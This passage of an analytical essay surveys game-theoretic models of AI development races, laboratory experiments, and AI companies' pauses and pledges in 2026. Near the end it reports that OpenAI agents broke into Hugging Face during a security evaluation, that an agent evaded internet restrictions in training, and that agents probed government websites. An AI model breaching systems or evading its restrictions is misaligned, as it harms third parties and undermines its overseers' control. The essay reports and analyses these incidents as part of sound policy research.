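| Research institute raises the signal rate to 0.3 and sells nothing | 6 | 2 | Waits |

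The research institute in the last row does the same research as the entrant but takes no customers, so it makes waiting much more attractive. It could even lead a more confident developer to wait. At a belief of 0.9, the established developer alone would deploy immediately, because it expects 6 from deploying and 4.5 from waiting. The institute's research raises the value of waiting to 6.75. A company doing the same research could have this effect only if it took less than about 11% of the market.

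These figures assume that if the established developer deploys now, it keeps all its customers after the entrant arrives. Suppose instead that the gain of 10 is the value of a steady income of 1 a year, and that some customers leave when the signal shows that the entrant's system is safe too. In the case without extra research, deploying now then beats waiting only if the established developer keeps more than 90% of the market. An entrant is therefore most likely to provoke an early release when customers find it hard to switch, because releasing early doesn't protect the established developer if they can switch easily.

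### A competitor that won't cut corners

Other models leave out learning and treat safety as something a developer gives up to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) introduced an early and influential model of this kind for AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it.

As in the race between states described earlier, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, s, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. But here the team with the highest score always wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and a losing team gets 1 - e, where e is its enmity towards the winner.

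Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the team behind can match its score by choosing s - Δ. The team behind gains by doing so if s - Δ is greater than (1 - e)s, its payoff from losing. To discourage it, the leader has to lower its safety level to Δ/e. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore chooses a very low safety level.

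If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the probability of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

The original model doesn't include a team that always chooses full safety. Adding one to a race with a single rival reduces the probability of disaster from 67% to 17%. If the rival is ahead, it can choose full safety too and still win, because the safety-first team won't lower its own safety level to catch up. If the rival is behind by 0.3, it has to reduce its safety level only to just under 0.7 to win.

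| Teams in the race | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| One ordinary team | 0% |
| One ordinary team and one safety-first team | 17% |
| Two ordinary teams | 67% |
| Two ordinary teams and one safety-first team | 67% |
| Three ordinary teams | 75% |

Replacing one of two ordinary teams with a safety-first team reduces the danger by three-quarters. Adding a safety-first team to a race between two ordinary teams changes nothing, because the ordinary teams still have to beat each other. Adding one when there was only a single team creates a danger, as in the example of the established developer that stopped waiting.

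In the two-team race with maximum enmity, the safety-first team never wins because its rival always cuts safety by just enough to beat it. The rule helps because the rival no longer has to cut safety any further.

A safety-first team could reduce the danger further by making its victory more acceptable to its rival. Bova and colleagues analyse a windfall clause, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. The pledges take effect only if every competitor signs, but a safety-first developer could make one alone. If its pledge lowered the rival's enmity from 1 to 0.4, the probability of disaster would fall from 17% to 6%, and the safety-first team would win 18% of the time.

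The result also holds when luck helps decide the winner, as in the race modeled by Emery-Xu and colleagues. If one of two equally capable states in that race always chooses full safety and decisiveness is 10, the other's best choice is a safety level of about 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls from 80% to 17%. At a decisiveness of 3, the probability falls from 33% to 9%.

These figures depend on the assumptions that the rival can adjust its safety level precisely, that the safety-first developer is as capable as its rival on average, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

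### When the most reckless player sets the level

A developer that merely worries more about disaster than its rivals do may behave no differently from them. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, begins with the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the paper's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

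The danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, so a player with tighter ones could relax them a little and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. Polborn shows that in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some value winning much less than others. How strict those restrictions can be depends only on the player most eager to win.

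A binding rule can lead a rival to accept less risk, an effect that fear alone does not have. In one of Polborn's examples, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and the probability of winning depends on the cube of a technology's strength. Two players accept at least a 6.7% risk of catastrophe. If one commits to restrictions that carry a 1% risk, the other's best reply carries a risk of about 2.2%. The second player loosens its restrictions enough to become the favourite, but loosening them further would add more danger than the better chance of winning is worth.

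The model also has an equilibrium in which no player restricts itself, because a player can't reduce the danger another player creates by tightening only its own restrictions. If one of two players commits to restrictions, that equilibrium disappears, but with three or more players, the others can still remain unrestricted because each faces danger from the rest.

### How many rivals remain

Polborn finds that the danger is greatest with two competitors, provided that nobody values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. If a small lead in strength is highly decisive, the lowest equilibrium risk is 42% with two players and 32% with five. A player with more rivals is less likely to win by loosening the restrictions slightly, but causing a catastrophe would be just as bad for it.

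A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. Both results can be right, because players in the earlier model do not draw on a limited pool of resources.

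Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, which is close to Tan's, is that a firm would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. She is quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work.

According to UChicago Harris, the model suggests that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues limit this claim to some environments. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect, but it would also increase the number of developers.

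Gan gives a condition for when rivals slow down. In that model, each lab keeps a basic value unless there is a catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize. If one lab slows down slightly, each of its N - 1 rivals becomes more likely to win. A rival then has more to lose from a catastrophe, so it has a reason to slow down. But if its chance of winning is still below one-half, the contest has also become closer for it, and a further head start would improve its chances by more than before.

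Gan shows that the first effect is stronger if the prize is more than N(N - 2) times a lab's basic value, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise the rivals speed up. With two labs, the condition always holds. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times the basic value, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. A little restraint is therefore less likely to spread when there are many labs.

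Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times the basic value, so a little restraint by one lab has almost no effect on its rivals. The lab has to slow down a lot before they slow down too. Even if it adopts the speed that a common rule would set, it achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it applied to all three labs.

### Caution without a threat

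A developer that holds back no matter what happens gives up the threat to speed up if its rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can keep both developers at the safe pace.

In the earlier example with a hazard of 10% a year, keeping to the safe pace together was worth ten years of current profit and racing together was worth 6.7. Suppose the rival knows that the safety-first firm will never go faster than the safe pace. If the rival races alone, its own progress raises its profit by 30% a year, while the safety-first firm's slower progress lowers it by only 10%. Even after allowing for the hazard, racing alone is worth 20 years of current profit, twice as much as keeping to the safe pace, so the rival races.

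If the hazard is above 15% a year, the rival is better off keeping to the safe pace even without the developer's threat to abandon its own caution. Below 5%, the threat wouldn't work. Between these limits, a developer can sustain a safe pace only if its caution depends on its rival's behaviour.

*Racing to Ruin* is more favourable to a developer that stops, because a rival that can see the stop will also stop once the danger is high enough. In the other model, the rival can keep growing at the expense of a firm that continues to develop slowly. In both models, the rival continues alone as long as the extra profit outweighs the hazard.

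### Founding a cautious competitor

The models support persuading an existing developer to adopt a safety-first rule more strongly than founding a new developer that has one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a safety-first team to the race never reduces the danger, but turning one of two ordinary teams into a safety-first team reduces it greatly. Founding a cautious company makes more sense if its founders expect it to replace an ordinary company that would otherwise have entered. With two ordinary teams already in the race, the probability of disaster would then be 67% if the new team were safety-first and 75% if it were ordinary.

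The best argument for founding a safety-first company is the research it would do. The company may find the signal sooner, develop better tests and publish results that make waiting worthwhile for its rivals. In the release example, an entrant that tripled the signal rate could take 60% of the market without provoking an early release. The founders can also argue that the company needs customers to pay for this research and powerful systems of its own to study.

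However, customers also make the company a threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that joining a race makes opponents more likely to race, and that the need for speed leaves less room for careful development. The release example shows that a new competitor could have this effect even if it never released anything early, because its rivals also respond to the sales they expect it to make later.

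The company must also keep its rule when doing so becomes expensive. If it entered a market with one ordinary developer and later became ordinary itself, the probability of disaster in the Armstrong model would rise from 17% to 67%. Investors may push it to abandon the rule. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that investors in AI companies are betting on speed.

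A safety-first leader may also have only about a year to find its signal before it loses the lead. In the scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader with a six-month lead can pause alone for about 12 months to do safety research before its rival overtakes it, though that figure largely reflects an assumption about how fast the rival can catch up. In the release example, a safe system has only a 10% chance of producing the signal within a year, or 26% if research triples the rate.

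A research institute that sells nothing would not take customers from the rival, and governments or several companies could pay for it. It would need access to systems as advanced as those it assessed. If companies refused that access, or if the decisive evidence came only from large numbers of users, the institute could not raise the signal rate by much, and the case for a cautious company with its own products would be stronger.

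## How the models compare with experiments and company conduct

The developers in these models work out their best reply and expect their rivals to do the same, but real people may not. Laboratory experiments can test parts of the theory under controlled conditions, whereas the record of AI companies in 2026 can only be compared with what the models predict.

### Free-riding in the laboratory

In 2017, Hoelzemann and Klein had 100 people in Sydney play Keller and colleagues' game in groups of two or three. The safe option paid 10 points a second. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, and if it was bad it paid nothing. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average.

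Players could see what the others in their group did and earned. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so players could learn from each other's results. In the rest, each player's risky option was good or bad independently of the others', so the others' results were useless. The table compares the two kinds of pairs.

| Behaviour in pairs | Results useful to both | Results useful only to oneself |
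|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the risky option before a success | 59% | 82% |
| The same, at beliefs between 0.23 and 0.34 | 51% | 78% |
| Players who began with the risky option and never returned after leaving it | 29% | 83% |
| Time with exactly one player experimenting | 63% | 20% |

The difference in the first row partly reflects faster learning, because two players' failures make both of them pessimistic sooner. The second row compares players with similar beliefs, so its difference is evidence of free-riding. With these payoffs, a lone player should experiment until the belief falls to 0.23.

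Players could have scored slightly more by using the threat to stop, which would have kept both experimenting until their belief fell to 0.23. Instead they kept swapping roles, which is closer to the turn-taking that Keller and colleagues describe. They had little reason to learn the better strategy, because by Hoelzemann and Klein's calculation it would have raised a player's expected score only from about 1,690 points to 1,699. A player alone could expect 1,621.

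The theory was less accurate at predicting when players would stop. In the two games that lasted long enough to test this, pairs with useful results still spent about half their time on the risky option at beliefs below 0.23, where they should have given up. They also held back when they were optimistic and should have experimented all the time. *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* reports another bandit experiment, in which players' errors tended towards too little experimentation, but the chance to learn from someone else also made a significant difference.

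These results give some support to the idea that a developer experiments more when it can't learn from a rival. However, the players with useless results still had partners who were experimenting, and no player had a partner who had promised not to experiment.

### Sharing a prize and hiding results

Adding a prize changes the incentives again. In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested a theory by Halac and colleagues on 56 people in Alaska. Two players each had up to two attempts to win a $40 prize. For each attempt, a player gave up $6 to draw a poker chip from a bag. There was a 20% chance that the bags contained no winning chips.

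Suppose a draw from a good bag wins 70% of the time. If both players fail and both know it, the probability that the bags are good falls to 0.26. Another draw for a winner-take-all prize is then worth $4.82, so neither player pays $6 for it. If results are secret and everyone who succeeds shares the prize, a player who has failed can still hope that the other has succeeded, and another draw is worth $8.32.

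If a good bag wins only 50% of the time, two failures are less discouraging, and a second draw is worth more than $6 under both sets of rules. So in theory, the better contest depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed. In the experiment, secrecy encouraged more attempts whether the prize was shared or winner-take-all, and secrecy with a shared prize worked best. When results were secret, a winner-take-all prize could discourage players from trying again after a failure.

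The contest differs from the research example, in which two developers that split a prize both did too little research because each received half even if only its rival had succeeded. In the contest, only players who succeed get a share, so nobody can profit by leaving the work to someone else. A fund that rewarded every company for proving its own system safe would work more like the contest. It might also pay for useful duplication, since a proof for one company's system may not apply to another's.

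### A race between people

Neither of those experiments lets players gain speed by taking risks. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Each played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. An unsafe move immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe move and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize.

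Only players who won or tied risked losing all their points for playing unsafe. If they had played unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the race. If they had done so in half the rounds, the risk was half as high.

People did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had registered that prediction before collecting the data. From the second round on, 56% of moves were unsafe in both versions. The share was 64% in a version with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. How much risk people took in a separate gamble did not predict how they played the race.

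Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns they had not registered in advance. Among players who had just made a safe move, the odds of an unsafe one were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

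The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of an unsafe move. That result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the player's first move is excluded. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again. These results only partly fit *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which the laggard is reckless, and the researchers warn against treating the associations as causal.

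### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, repeated the race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

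Some models reacted to the level of risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while GPT-5-nano's choices were more closely related to its position in the race.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behaviour in the race under one description is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave under another, let alone to how a company would behave.

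It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%.

GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84% to 87% of the time across the three group sizes. These figures can't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

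### A race without a safety-first player

In both versions of the race, players know the risk from the start. No breakthrough signal can arrive, so nobody can hold a system back while waiting for one. A setback harms only the player who suffers it, so there is no shared disaster.

Both experiments also lack a player who is committed to safety, since everyone can play unsafe at any time. But the payoffs show how a calculating rival would respond to a player who never played unsafe. The table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length (own illustration).

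| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe round against a player who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A rival needs only one unsafe round to beat a player who is always safe, because the safe player never catches up. At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, a second unsafe round would only lower the rival's expected payoff. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race, the rival cuts safety by just enough to win.

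People might behave differently. They played unsafe less often after an opponent's safe move, but that opponent could still have retaliated. If players knew their opponent would never retaliate, they might feel less pressure, or they might take advantage of the opponent. Telling some players that their opponent had to play safe in every round would help separate these two reactions.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulate a population in which strategies that earn more tend to spread. In their main simulation, always playing safe is not the leading strategy at any of the three risk levels. At the 90% risk level, the most successful strategy starts with a safe move and then copies the opponent's last move. A player using it threatens to answer an unsafe move with another, and a safety-first developer gives up that threat.

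### Pausing only with a lead

Evidence from AI companies in 2026 is observational, since the companies themselves chose whether to pause, and much else was changing at the same time. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous systems. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

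Anthropic's old pledge was close to a safety-first rule. Its new one resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race, who can take more precautions when further ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a moderate danger can lead to the opposite rule, under which the leader slows down only if its rival will soon catch up and slow down too. The new pledge makes more sense if Anthropic expects a rival that catches up to keep going.

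The policy can't show that competition reduces caution. It states what Anthropic would do in a situation that may never arise, and the company could have had other reasons for changing it, such as doubts that it could carry out the old pledge.

### Pausing after an incident

OpenAI's pauses look more like bad-news learning. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The company later paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting that run.

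In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and then shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits Keller and Rady's version in which even good machines sometimes fail, except that OpenAI also expected to make its systems safer before resuming.

The immediate cause of the September pause is uncertain. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had evaded restrictions during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI had a reason to stop that did not depend on competition. It was also under political pressure because a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach earlier that month (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

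### Promising to be watched

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

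The pledges resemble Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion of outside evaluators. But the companies matched each other's promises about monitoring, not about speed, and in the pacing model, both developers can still race even with better monitoring.

Altman's reply also isn't clear evidence that one company's commitment leads another to make one. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI had its own reasons to accept outside evaluators, whatever Anthropic did.

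### Meta, Google and Anthropic's later delay

Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. The delay resembles the behavior of a lone developer that keeps testing until it is satisfied with the results. But Meta also cited security concerns, and the delay doesn't show how much weight it gave to its rivals' plans.

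Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Two days is very little time to prepare a launch, so Google had probably planned it before it knew of OpenAI's decision, even though the timing suggests a rival taking a market that a cautious developer left open. *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026), by Business Today, described restricted initial access, which resembles the beta test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

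Anthropic's delay in November came about two months after OpenAI's and resembles the copied stops in *Racing to Ruin*, except that it was temporary and firms in that model stop for good. The breaches during testing that Scripps News reported could have led Anthropic to pause even if OpenAI had carried on. An observer would have to know what Anthropic had planned before OpenAI paused to tell whether it copied OpenAI or something else caused both delays.
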